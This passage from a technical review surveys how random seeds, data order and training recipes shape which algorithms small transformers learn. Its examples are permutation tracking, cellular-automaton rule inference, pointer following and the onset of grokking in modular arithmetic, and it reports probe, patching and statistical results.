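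All the parity-associative networks they examined for three objects had this prism, but which orders shared a cluster varied between networks. The even orders can be paired with the odd ones in six ways, so two networks can differ in form even when both use the parity-associative algorithm.

Li, Guo and Andreas leave the merging operation, comp, unspecified because different runs seem to represent the second part differently. Comp has to use the parity of the pieces it merges as well as their pairs, because the pairs alone don't determine which pair the result belongs to. In the pairing above, doing nothing (ABC) and swapping positions 1 and 2 (BAC) belong to the same pair, but moving the last object to the front afterwards gives CAB and CBA, which belong to different pairs. A proof by Zhang and Li (2026) in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* implies that all six pairings have this problem.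 This may partly explain why networks seem to have trouble merging reliably, although neither paper tests that explanation.

### Telling the two apart with probes and patching

At each layer, Li, Guo and Andreas trained one linear probe to read the current order and another to read its parity. Under both algorithms, the order probe should succeed on sequences about twice as long with each further layer. In an ideal tree, it would be right for 32 of the 100 positions after layer 5, 64 after layer 6 and all of them after layer 7. Trained networks of both types showed a similar, roughly exponential rise.

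The parity probe separates the two types. In parity-associative networks, parity can be decoded from the early middle layers onwards, well before the order can. At around the second layer, a probe for the order of three objects assigns a probability of about 1/3 to the right answer, as expected if only the parity were available. In associative networks, a linear probe can decode the parity only at the final layer, and in some of these networks it can't do so at any layer.

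The activations still contain the parity information, because the order is decodable and determines the parity. A linear probe fails because it can only find a flat boundary, and no flat boundary separates the activations for even orders from those for odd orders. The linear black-and-white probes for Othello failed for a similar reason.

Activation patching tests what the network uses. Li, Guo and Andreas took a clean sequence and a corrupted one that differed only in the first reordering. They ran the network on the corrupted sequence but replaced its activations at one layer, from the first position up to a chosen position, with those from the clean run. They scored the effect as

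restoration = (D with patch − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

where D is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer.

At the input, only the first position differs, so patching that position is enough. In later layers of an associative network, information about the first reordering has spread to later positions, so the patched stretch must grow exponentially to restore the answer. Parity-associative networks show the same pattern when the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity. When the parities differ, the pattern changes at about layers 3 to 5. By then, the last position holds the parity of the corrupted sequence, so patching the earlier positions gives an answer with the wrong parity. Averaged over both cases, the results for parity-associative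 networks show a middle region of partial restoration that is absent in associative networks.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the order | Longer sequences with each layer | Longer sequences with each layer |
| Linear probe for parity | Works at the last layer or not at all | Works from the early middle layers |
| Patching, answers of opposite parity | Patched stretch grows exponentially | Wrong parity once the network has computed it |
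| Attention heads that favour odd reorderings | None found | Found in the first few layers |

Every network that looked associative in the probing tests also looked associative under patching, and the same held for the parity-associative networks. Attention patterns supported the same classification. In a parity-associative network for three objects, one head attended significantly more to odd reorderings than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure for any head in an associative network was 3%. With five objects, the figures were 84% and 6%.

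Li, Guo and Andreas also refitted the probes ten times for each type, on different subsets of the data, and the standard deviation in accuracy was below 0.001. These repeats did not retrain the network. Matching an algorithm's signatures is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network implements it. The signatures rule out an algorithm that works one step at a time, for example, but a network could pass every test without following the update rules exactly.

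They also count against a third possibility, that the networks use an algorithm for three objects that computes the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. This algorithm tracks the parity of the swaps and the number of rotations mod 3, and reverses the direction of a rotation whenever a swap moves past it. No network showed signs of using it, so the networks did not converge on the shallowest solution.

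### How often each algorithm appears

To find out what determines the choice, Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia networks of several sizes, some from pretrained weights and some from random ones, using up to 12 different data orders. They sorted the networks by behaviour after 10,000 training steps, using the accuracy of the predicted order and of its parity at each sequence length, rather than running the full set of probes and patches on all of them. The proportions below are therefore based on a behavioural test that matches the internal signatures.

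GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia networks tended towards the associative algorithm when pretrained and towards the parity-associative one when trained from random weights. Model size made little difference. In a few categories of training, some networks learned neither algorithm.

Pretrained GPT-2 networks learned both algorithms even when the runs differed only in the order of the data. All copies of a given size start with the same weights, so different starting weights cannot explain why about half of them learn each algorithm. In the networks trained from random weights, the starting weights and the data order may both contribute, and the reported proportions do not separate their effects.

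"About evenly" is a rough estimate. Li, Guo and Andreas plot the proportions as bars and give no counts in the text. The only exact count comes from a side experiment with five GPT-2 networks, two of which learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one. On its own, that result is compatible with a true rate for the associative algorithm anywhere between 5% and 85% (a 95% confidence interval). Even a six-to-six split over 12 runs would only narrow the range to between 21% and 79%. So there is good evidence that both algorithms occur regularly in GPT-2, but weaker evidence of how often each occurs.

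If runs were evenly split between the two algorithms, three runs would all learn the same one a quarter of the time, and a researcher might then conclude that the design always leads to that algorithm.

A smaller experiment shows how this could cause confusion. Li, Guo and Andreas trained Pythia networks on a version of the three-object task in ordinary English, with instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3". The pretrained network showed signs of the parity-associative algorithm, while the one trained from random weights looked more associative, which is the reverse of the main result. This might mean that English instructions change which algorithm pretraining favours. But the paper shows only one network of each kind, and since each kind of Pythia network only tends to favour one algorithm, two runs that went against the trend could produce the same result.

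It is also unclear whether larger language models use either algorithm when they follow events in ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that they retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is known, rather than building up the state step by step across tokens or layers. The choice between the two algorithms may therefore be specific to networks trained to give the state after every step.

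### When the two types separate

The two types of run can be told apart by step 10,000, about 7% of the way through full training, which takes about 140,000 steps at a batch size of 128. In an associative run, accuracy on the order and accuracy on its parity rise together, first for short sequences and then for longer ones. A parity-associative run first learns to give the right parity over the full 100 reorderings, and only then learns to give the right order.

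The form of the representation therefore affects what counts as its onset. A parity-associative run would cross a threshold on parity accuracy early, while the network still can't identify the correct order among the 3, or 60, that share that parity. In an associative run, crossing the same threshold would reflect progress on the order itself. Associative runs also tended to converge faster and reach a lower loss. Li, Guo and Andreas do not report how much the onset step varies between runs of the same type, so their results do not show how much timing varies for reasons other than the choice of algorithm.

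In the side experiment, Li, Guo and Andreas trained the five GPT-2 networks on the first 10 reorderings of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and finally all 100. They expected short sequences to make parity less useful and so favour the associative algorithm, but the schedule had no obvious effect on which algorithm the networks learned. After training on 25 reorderings, all five networks gave both the order and the parity perfectly up to that length. At the next stage, the two associative networks could extend what they had learned to 50 reorderings, but the three parity-associative networks could not.

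The difference persists after training. Li, Guo and Andreas tested the networks on sequences of various lengths and recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In associative networks, this length was the same for the order and the parity. In parity-associative networks, the parity stayed accurate for longer sequences than the order did. Associative networks generally did better on longer sequences. Two runs with almost the same accuracy at the training lengths can therefore behave quite differently on longer sequences.

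### Steering the choice

Li, Guo and Andreas could push networks towards either algorithm by first training them on another task.

| First stage of training | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|
| Predict the parity of a sequence | Parity-associative, in GPT-2 and Pythia |
| Predict the next token in documents with topics | Associative, in GPT-2 and Pythia |
| Predict the next token in random documents | No change in the proportions |

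In the most direct test, networks that had first learned to predict parity used it when they later had to predict the order. This worked even with pretrained Pythia networks, which would otherwise tend towards the associative algorithm. Adding a second objective that rewarded an early layer for making parity linearly decodable also consistently led to the parity-associative algorithm.

Each document with a topic was a sequence of 100 reorderings of three objects, and the topic made some reorderings much more common than others. In one topic, a single reordering made up 94% of the tokens. Networks that started from random weights and trained on these documents first always learned the associative algorithm afterwards. A second set of topics had the same effect. Training first on the random documents, which used the same tokens without topics, had no effect, so the result is not just due to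 more training or familiarity with the tokens. The experiments do not explain why learning about topics favours the associative algorithm.

Without a first training stage to steer it, a GPT-2 network may learn either way of computing the state, and the order of the data can determine which. After a suitable first stage, networks of the same design learn the same one in nearly every run. A change to the training can therefore almost remove the seed's influence, even when the task and the network's design stay the same.

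### Both "highly stochastic" and deterministic

Li, Guo and Andreas call the choice of algorithm "highly stochastic" but also "a deterministic function of four factors": the architecture, the size, the initialization scheme and the order of the training data.

Both can be true because they hold different things fixed. Training is a computation, so the same inputs should give the same result:

algorithm learned = f(architecture, size, starting weights, data order)

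If a researcher fixes all four, the result is determined. But researchers usually choose the first three and draw the data order at random, so the probability of the associative algorithm is the share of possible data orders for which f gives that result. This share is about half for a pretrained GPT-2 and well above half for a pretrained Pythia. The choice of algorithm is random in the sense that a researcher who knows only the design and the starting weights cannot predict it.

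Knowing the data order would not help much in practice, because nobody has found a feature of the order that favours one algorithm. The only known way to find out which algorithm a particular order leads to is to train on it, and about 10,000 steps are enough because the types separate early.

The second statement needs qualifying. Choosing an initialization scheme, such as "random weights", does not fix the result, because two runs can follow the same scheme and start with different weights. The formula above therefore uses the starting weights themselves. The list also omits hardware. If rounding differences matter as much here as they did in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, repeating a run could produce a different algorithm even with all four factors fixed. Li, Guo and Andreas do not report repeating a run with the same data order, so it is unknown how often, if ever, this happens.

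### Runs that stop at parity

In a parity-associative run, the network learns parity in the first of two phases. Zhang and Li found that smaller transformers often do not reach the second. They trained networks with four layers and about three million parameters on sequences of 100 reorderings, usually with three seeds for each kind of reordering. Beyond the first few positions, the networks trained on three, four and five objects generally gave the right parity but did no better than chance at choosing among the orders with that parity.

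| Objects | Orders with the right parity | Accuracy from guessing among them | Measured accuracy when the parity was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| 4 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| 5 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest result across runs, so this failure was very consistent. Accuracy on the parity itself varied more, from 79.36% to 99.99% with five objects. In a separate set of five four-layer networks trained on five objects, every network ended with only the parity. These figures come from the networks' predictions, not from probes.

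Zhang and Li also explain why networks stop at parity and not at some other partial answer. Suppose a network knows how often each reordering has occurred but not in which order. They prove that the only facts it can always get right about the objects' current order are those that depend on parity alone. For long random sequences, its accuracy on the full order approaches that of guessing among the orders with the right parity. Their networks seem close to this situation, because shuffling the earlier part of a sequence barely changed the predictions at later positions.

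More training did not necessarily help. One network tracking four objects trained for five million steps and still gave the full order reliably for only the first nine positions. Depth may be part of the reason, since an ideal tree of merges with four layers covers at most 16 reorderings, while Pythia-160M's 12 layers are easily enough for 100.

Another possible reason is that the training signal gets weak. Each example pushes the network towards one particular order, but examples with the same parity and different orders push in different directions. Zhang and Li found that in nine transformers these pushes almost cancelled out at position 40, with a sum only 0.8% to 3.3% of what it would have been if they had all pointed the same way. Changing the training signal did not get the networks any further, so it is still unresolved whether this cancellation keeps them stuck.

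*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that networks that write out intermediate steps before answering were more sensitive to the seed, and harder to train, when tracking five objects than when computing parity or evaluating logical formulas. It suggests that the longer written steps make training noisier, and that the networks may have needed more training.

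Zhang and Li saw more variety in recurrent networks, which read one reordering at a time and update a stored state. They trained three LSTMs and three GRUs on five objects. One LSTM narrowed the 120 possible orders to 24, then 6, then 2, and finally the exact order, without a stage at which it had only the parity. All three GRUs went through the parity stage first, which left 60 possible orders, and then narrowed these to 12 and then 3. Only two of them reached the exact order before training ended.

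## Cellular automata and pointer-following: runs that never start to learn

The networks that stopped at parity had still learned part of the answer. In two studies from 2026, some runs learn a hidden process well while others of the same design do little better than guessing. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) trained transformers to work out the rule of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by one local rule. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to follow a chain of pointers. Only the second study probes the networks' activations, so only it can show what a failed network represents.

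### Working out a rule from eight frames

Guo and Liu's 8×8 grid has black or white cells and edges that wrap around. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. Two colours and nine possible counts make 18 situations, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 rules. Guo and Liu used half for training and the other half for testing.

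The network receives eight frames and predicts the next eight one at a time, adding each prediction to its input. To predict the next colour of a white cell with three black neighbours, it can find an earlier cell in the same situation and copy that cell's colour from the following frame. Guo and Liu kept only the test cases in which the first eight frames contain every situation that comes up later, so the answer is always available.

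Unlike the board in Othello, the grid is visible in the input. Only the rule is hidden, and it stays the same throughout a sequence. The experiment therefore measures whether a network infers a fixed rule, not whether it tracks a changing state. It measures this only through the network's predictions.

The score is strict sequence accuracy, the share of test cases in which all 8 × 64 = 512 predicted cells are right. A network that got 99.9% of cells right, with independent errors, would get every cell right in only about 60% of cases (0.999^512). A predictor that ignores the evidence in the first eight frames scores 0.041, or 84 of the 2,048 cases. In those cases, the grid presumably soon settles into an easily guessed pattern.

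### The width experiment

Guo and Liu trained a standard transformer at four widths (the number of activations per token), with three seeds each. The wider networks also have more layers, so the experiment doesn't separate width from depth. These are the scores on unseen rules after 40,000 steps:

| Width and depth | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 2 layers | 0.179 | 0.286 | 0.312 |
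| 128, 4 layers | 0.926 | 0.765 | 0.878 |
| 192, 6 layers | 0.490 | 0.041 | 0.589 |
| 256, 8 layers | 0.041 | 0.848 | 0.693 |

At each of the two larger widths, one of the three runs stayed at the floor. The width-256 average of 0.527 is far from the score of any of its three runs. The two stuck runs had identical scores on new sequences from the training rules (0.0547), so they had probably converged on the same way of ignoring the evidence. The runs that escaped did about as well on unseen rules as on training rules, which means that they were inferring the rule rather than recalling it, though some did this much better than others.

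When Guo and Liu trained networks on a single fixed rule, Conway's Game of Life, all four sizes reached a perfect score from every seed. Some runs stayed at floor performance, but only when the networks had to infer the rule. The stuck networks were therefore not simply too small or unable to apply a rule.

Every run that escaped did so within 18,000 steps, and no run escaped between 40,000 and 200,000. If stuck runs had the same small chance of escaping at every step, some should escape late. But Guo and Liu trained only two stuck runs to 200,000 steps, both at width 256, and did not extend the stuck run at width 192. Even if each of the two had a 50% chance of escaping during the extra 160,000 steps, both would stay stuck a quarter of the time.

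Some design changes affected all three seeds in the same way. The width-128 network had started to learn with every seed, but when Guo and Liu removed its learned position information, all three runs stayed at 0.041. They also tried giving each token the 3×3 neighbourhood of its cell in the previous frame, which put the neighbourhood and the resulting cell state at the same position. All six runs with this change, at widths 64 and 128, scored above 0.998. They did not test it at the two widths where runs had got stuck.

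### The seed that escaped once and got stuck once

At width 256, seed 43 scored 0.848 in the 40,000-step run, but a separate 200,000-step run with the same seed and width never escaped and ended at 0.023. Guo and Liu conclude that the seed alone does not decide whether a run escapes.

They do not say what differed between the two runs besides their length. Their software generates each training example from the seed and an index, so both runs probably received the same examples in the same order. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, is a likelier difference. Guo and Liu's general recipe raises it for 500 steps and then lowers it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. If the curve covers the full length of each run, as is usual, the rates would have been as follows, as a share of the peak:

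| Step | 40,000-step run | 200,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1,000 | 0.9996 | 1.0000 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 18,000 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 40,000 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The lower learning rate in the shorter run may have made it easier to escape. By step 18,000, the last point at which any run escaped, the two rates would have differed by about a third. But seed 44 escaped in both its short and its long run, and seed 42 still did not escape when the peak rate was halved.

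The other explanation is that the difference in rates mattered only because it disturbed the run. If training is as unstable here as in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, a difference of 0.04% at step 1,000 could decide whether a run escapes or gets stuck, and so could rounding differences between two graphics processors. Repeating the 40,000-step run of seed 43 several times with the same schedule would help distinguish the two explanations, but Guo and Liu report no such repeats.

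Sesodia and colleagues report that hardware affects the outcome. Training with a given seed gives the same result every time on one type of graphics processor, but the same seed on another type diverges within a few hundred steps. For some seeds, the model trained on the second type could follow a different number of pointers. A seed therefore determines the outcome only if the hardware and the rest of the training recipe are also fixed.

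A small change to a network's starting weights can stop it from learning the Game of Life. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) trained the smallest network of their design that can compute the next frame, which has 25 weights. They had already found weights by hand that solve the task perfectly, so any failure was a failure of training. They trained 64 of these networks on the same examples from different random starting weights, and three (about 4.7%) learned the rule. When they reversed the sign of one randomly chosen weight in a successful set of starting weights and trained again, the network failed about 20% of the time. With four to six signs reversed, it failed more than half the time.

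Each weight matters far more in such a small network than in one with 6.6 million weights, so these rates do not apply to Guo and Liu's transformers. The effect of size also seems to differ. Springer and Kenyon's networks learned the rule more than half the time once they had at least three times as many filters, whereas Guo and Liu's stuck runs were at the larger sizes.

### How often runs get stuck

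Three seeds per width are too few to estimate precisely how often runs get stuck. One stuck run in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 1% and 91%. It is also unclear whether larger networks get stuck more often. If size had no effect and two of the twelve 40,000-step runs got stuck, both would be among the six runs with larger networks 23% of the time.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), reports results from more seeds. They trained looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. The task was again to track the order of five objects, but with only the 60 reorderings that take an even number of swaps. Parity is then always even, so a network can't use it as a partial answer.

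Of 22 seeds, eight learned to track long sequences, and the rest never got past the second reordering. That is a success rate of 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 59%. The counts are based on the networks' answers rather than on probes, but they show the same split between runs that learn the process and runs that barely start.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the failures by starting from the weights of a successful run. All four networks started this way learned to track the objects with a different number of loops. Their networks never learned the full set of 120 reorderings under the usual schedule, but all ten runs succeeded when the networks were first trained for longer on combining just two reorderings. A first training stage had similarly influenced the choice between the two tracking algorithms.

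### Following pointers around a cycle

In Sesodia and colleagues' task, 16 numbered nodes form a cycle, each pointing to the next. The prompt lists the pointers in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. If the pointers include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, four hops from node 3 lead to node 9. The network trains on questions with 1 to 15 hops and predicts every token of the prompt, but it never receives the intermediate nodes (here 11, 6 and 2) as targets. The world state is the node reached after each hop.

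Sesodia and colleagues compared a looped transformer that applies a four-layer block eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer. Both run 32 layers of computation, but the ordinary one has eight times as many parameters. They trained five seeds in each main condition for 100,000 steps, and counted a seed as solving the task if it answered at least 80% of questions correctly at every number of hops.

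| Peak learning rate | Looped network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.001, with extra losses | not tested | 2 of 5 |

The extra losses trained layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the next token as well. Every run had failed without these losses, but adding them made the outcome depend on the seed. For the looped network, the seed had no visible effect on the outcome at the two higher learning rates but determined it at the lowest.

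The looped networks' results also depended heavily on the seed in a harder version of the task, with 32 nodes in the cycle and a learning rate of 0.0003. The three looped networks could reliably follow six, zero and one hops, while all three ordinary networks could follow only one hop.

The failed runs stopped improving early, as Guo and Liu's did. The ordinary network's loss at the high learning rate fell by 0.005 to 0.023 over the last 70,000 steps. In the looped runs that solved the task at that rate, the loss fell by 0.03 to 0.07.

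### What the probes found in each seed

After every layer, Sesodia and colleagues read the activations at the last token before the answer. They trained one linear probe for each hop to name the node reached, then trained a control probe on shuffled labels and subtracted its score:

selectivity = accuracy with true labels − accuracy with shuffled labels

In this study, a node counts as decodable where selectivity is at least 0.5. On an untrained looped network, probe accuracy stayed within 0.008 of the 1-in-16 chance level.

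The table shows the first layer at which each node became decodable on four-hop questions. These layers were measured in the finished network, so they describe the form of its representation, not when it appeared during training. The last column is the share of questions the network answered correctly.

| Network and learning rate | Seed | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 (answer) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
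| Looped, 0.001 | 42 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |
| | 43 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 1.00 |
| | 44 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 1.00 |
| | 45 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 1.00 |
| | 46 | 8 | 12 | never | 32 | 0.65 |
| Looped, 0.0003 | 42 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 1.00 |
| | 43 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 1.00 |
| | 44 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary, 0.001 | 42 | 27 | never | never | never | 0.07 |
| | 43 | never | never | never | never | 0.07 |
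| | 44 | 31 | never | never | never | 0.08 |
| | 45 | 27 | never | never | never | 0.09 |
| | 46 | 30 | never | never | never | 0.17 |
| Ordinary, 0.0003 | 42 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 1.00 |
| | 43 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 1.00 |
| | 44 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary, 0.001, extra losses | 44 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 | 0.86 |
| | 45 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 | 1.00 |

In every looped seed, the nodes that became decodable did so in hop order, but the depth at which they did so varied more. At the higher learning rate, the answer became decodable at layer 16 from seed 42 and at layer 28 from seed 45, although both networks answered every question correctly. Differences of four layers between these networks mean little, because Sesodia and colleagues probed them only at the end of each pass through the block.

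The difference between designs was larger. The looped networks worked through the hops gradually, while in the ordinary networks that solved the task at the lower rate, nearly all the hops became decodable between layers 25 and 32.

Even a count of five out of five depends on the measure. Seed 46 of the looped network passed the test for solving the task but answered only 65% of four-hop questions correctly in the probing data. The test during training scored the last of five questions about the same cycle. That question sometimes repeats an earlier one, so a network can get about 36% right by copying. The probing data scored the first question, when there was nothing to copy.

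A network can also answer well without decodable intermediate nodes. Sesodia and colleagues trained another looped design, with a two-layer block applied 16 times. One of its seeds answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, but the nodes for hops 2 to 7 never reached the threshold. On four-hop questions, that seed's peak selectivity for hops 2 and 3 was 0.33 and 0.30, compared with 0.96 for both hops in another seed. The first seed may have stored the nodes in a form that a linear probe decodes poorly, or computed the answer in a different way. A researcher with only the probe results might have mistaken it for a failed run.

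To test whether the main looped networks use the state, Sesodia and colleagues copied in activations from a question about the same cycle with a different starting node. If the network uses these activations, it should continue from them and give the other question's answer. In two of the three seeds they plot, it always did so when the copying came after the second pass through the block. In the third, the copying had to come after the sixth pass. The networks therefore use the copied state, but the seed affects how many passes it takes before that state is enough to determine the answer.

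### Whether a failed run holds part of the state

Guo and Liu's stuck networks predict as if they had no evidence about the rule, but their activations may still contain it. A stuck network might count each cell's black neighbours correctly and still fail to match that count with an earlier outcome. Guo and Liu point out that the correct value of every intermediate quantity is known in their task, which makes it well suited to probing, but they did not probe the stuck runs.

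Four of the five failed ordinary networks in Sesodia and colleagues' study held the first node in decodable form, but none held any later node. The four made the first hop at about the same depth as the successful networks at the lower rate. Those successful networks could complete the other three hops within a few layers, so running out of depth doesn't fully explain the failure.

It is less clear whether the failed networks use the first node. They answered 7% to 17% of the four-hop questions correctly, compared with about 6% for always writing the same node. Sesodia and colleagues copied activations only between runs of looped networks, so they didn't test whether the first node affects the failed networks' wrong answers. The failed networks may also represent the later nodes to some degree, since a node with a selectivity of 0.4 would count as never decodable, and a nonlinear probe might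 find more.

An image task gives a clearer case of a failed run in which the network holds information it needs. In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) combined two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing in one image. The network had to classify one picture if the digits matched and the other if they didn't. With some seeds, it did not learn to choose the right picture within 1,000 passes through the data. Linear probes could still read the class of each digit at every layer of a stuck network, but they were worse at reading which picture to classify than in a successful one. The stuck network had not learned to compare the digits and use the result to choose a picture, a failure that Hoffmann and colleagues trace to attention.

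However, their successful network also used a different attention setting, so the seed wasn't the only difference. Sesodia and colleagues could have made a cleaner comparison with their ordinary networks with extra losses, where two seeds succeeded and three failed under the same recipe, but they probed only the two that succeeded.

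## Modular arithmetic: how widely the moment of grokking varies

Some runs on cellular automata and pointer-following never started to learn. With suitable settings, most runs on modular arithmetic eventually learn the task, so researchers can measure how much learning time varies with the seed. The usual task is addition modulo a prime p. The network receives two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and outputs their sum, minus p if the sum is p or more. For example, 40 + 30 = 11 modulo 59.

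Modular arithmetic experiments provide evidence about when a network learns a structure, because learning comes in a sudden jump, and about what form that structure takes, because researchers understand it unusually well. They can't show whether a world representation forms. The network sees both numbers at once and answers once, so it has no changing state to track.

### A late jump and a circle of numbers

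There are p² possible sums, or 12,769 for p = 113. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. Typically, the network soon memorizes the training sums while its accuracy on the others stays near chance. Then, sometimes tens of thousands of steps later, its accuracy on unseen sums climbs to nearly 100%. This late jump, called grokking, often depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with smaller weights. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues let three networks memorize their training sums and then kept training them as usual, and all three grokked. In six others, they either removed weight decay after memorization or held the overall size of the weights constant, and none grokked.

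Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that trained networks usually arrange the numbers in circles. The network's first layer turns each number a into a list of activations, and two directions in that list hold approximately the point

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers lie in order around the circle, as on a clock face. With p = 59 and k = 17, each number is 17/59 of a turn past the one before. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles, and full turns can be ignored, just as multiples of p can in modular addition.

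This structure can start to form before the jump in accuracy. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) found that individual neurons became steadily more specialized in single frequencies during the plateau, while accuracy on unseen sums did not improve. The onset times below are all based on accuracy or loss, so onsets defined by internal structure could be much earlier.

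### Why a small difference at the start can cause a long delay

Suppose that solving the task depends on one useful direction in the network's weights, such as a faint version of one circle, and that training strengthens this direction in proportion to its current strength. If it starts with strength a0, its strength after t steps is

a(t) = a0 · exp(λt)

where λ is the growth rate per step. Suppose also that the network generalizes once the strength reaches a level A. Setting a(T) = A and solving for T gives the onset:

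T = ln(A/a0) / λ

A run that starts with a tenth of another run's strength has its onset ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, steps later. With λ = 0.001 per step, the delay is about 2,300 steps. With A = 1, the onsets are:

| Starting strength a0 | Onset T |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,605 steps |
| 0.001 | 6,908 steps |
| 0.0001 | 9,210 steps |

Each tenfold difference adds the same number of steps, so the relative delay shrinks from 50% between the first two rows to 33% between the last two.

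The formula also gives a rough estimate of the spread. Suppose random starting weights give the direction a strength drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and only the size of that strength matters, not its sign. Then ln(a0) has a standard deviation of about 1.11, whatever the width of the curve, and the onset has a standard deviation of 1.11/λ, or about 1,110 steps. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.001, the average onset is about 7,500 steps and the coefficient of variation is about 15%.

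This calculation assumes that only one direction matters, that it grows exponentially from the first step, unaffected by random noise during training, and that λ and A are the same in every run. Real runs may violate any of these. For example, if a different selection of training sums lowered λ by 10%, the onset would come 11% later even with the same a0. If several directions could each solve the task, a run would need only one of them to start strong, so the spread would probably be smaller.

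Truong and colleagues derive a formula of the same shape from a different process. They measure V, the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks exponentially after memorization. If the network generalizes when V falls from V_mem to a threshold V*, then

delay after memorization ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2 · κ · learning rate · weight decay)

The constant κ corrects for the optimizer, which shrinks the weights more slowly than the simplest theory predicts. It is about 0.24 in the one-layer transformers. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1, V_mem = 11,900, V* = 2,500 and κ = 0.25, the delay is about 3,100 steps.

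They set the formula's constants using one combination of settings, then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Runs with identical settings differ by about 20%, so a formula that ignores the seed can't do much better. In this formula, the seed could affect the delay through V_mem, V* or κ.

### Hu and colleagues' map of training routes

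Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had earlier examined how slow runs differ from fast ones. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, they trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with 40 seeds. Some runs converged thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) sooner than others.

At each checkpoint, Hu and colleagues computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. This kind of model assigns each checkpoint to one of a few hidden states and assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. The result is a map of the routes that runs take through training. Every run memorized its training sums in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3, but the runs took different routes between them. The three routes that Hu and colleagues describe differ in how much the overall size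 of the weights fell on leaving state 1:

| Route | Fall in weight size on leaving state 1, in standard deviations | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 1.68 | Fastest |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.59 | Slower |
| 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | 2.08 | Slowest |

The fastest route included an intermediate fall. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and time spent in it is associated with later convergence. States 2 and 5 meet this definition.

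The share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variance in convergence time. Part of this fit is automatic, because a run that converges late must spend more time in the states before convergence. The fitted coefficients for states 1, 2 and 5 are 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95, so the regression is close to adding up the time spent before state 3. It doesn't show that entering a detour causes the delay.

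Changing the training recipe gave clearer evidence. Hu and colleagues added layer normalization, which keeps activations at a standard scale, and reduced the batch size. The networks converged about 30 times faster, and every run took the same route. With an image classifier, they did the opposite and removed two of its usual stabilizing components. All 40 runs had followed one route with the components in place. Without them, some runs took a fast route and converged after 3,530 steps on average (standard deviation 460), while others took a slow route and converged after 7,260 (standard deviation 3,010). How much the seed affects timing therefore depends on the recipe as well as the task. Hu and colleagues made two changes at once in each case, so the results do not show which one mattered more.

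### How much the onset varies

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) measured how much the onset of grokking varies between seeds under fixed settings. Kataria trained small networks without attention on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, and defined onset as the first step at which test accuracy exceeded 95%. Kataria tried 384 combinations of settings with one seed each, then retrained ten of them from five seeds. The median coefficient of variation in onset was 8%. The highest reported value was 18%, for a combination with weak weight decay, near the boundary where networks stop grokking within the 150,000 steps allowed.

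Kataria's own table of the ten combinations contradicts this maximum. It lists 68% for one combination, in which only four of the five runs grokked, and omits the combination with 18%. The four runs grokked early, after 350 steps on average, so differences of only a few hundred steps can produce a very high coefficient. For example, onsets of 200, 200, 300 and 700 steps would give 68%.

Judging by the table, Kataria seems to have tested accuracy every 100 steps, which would hide smaller differences between fast runs. Another fast setting has an average onset of 420 steps and a standard deviation of 45, which matches four onsets at step 400 and one at step 500. A third has a standard deviation of zero, with all five onsets at step 300.

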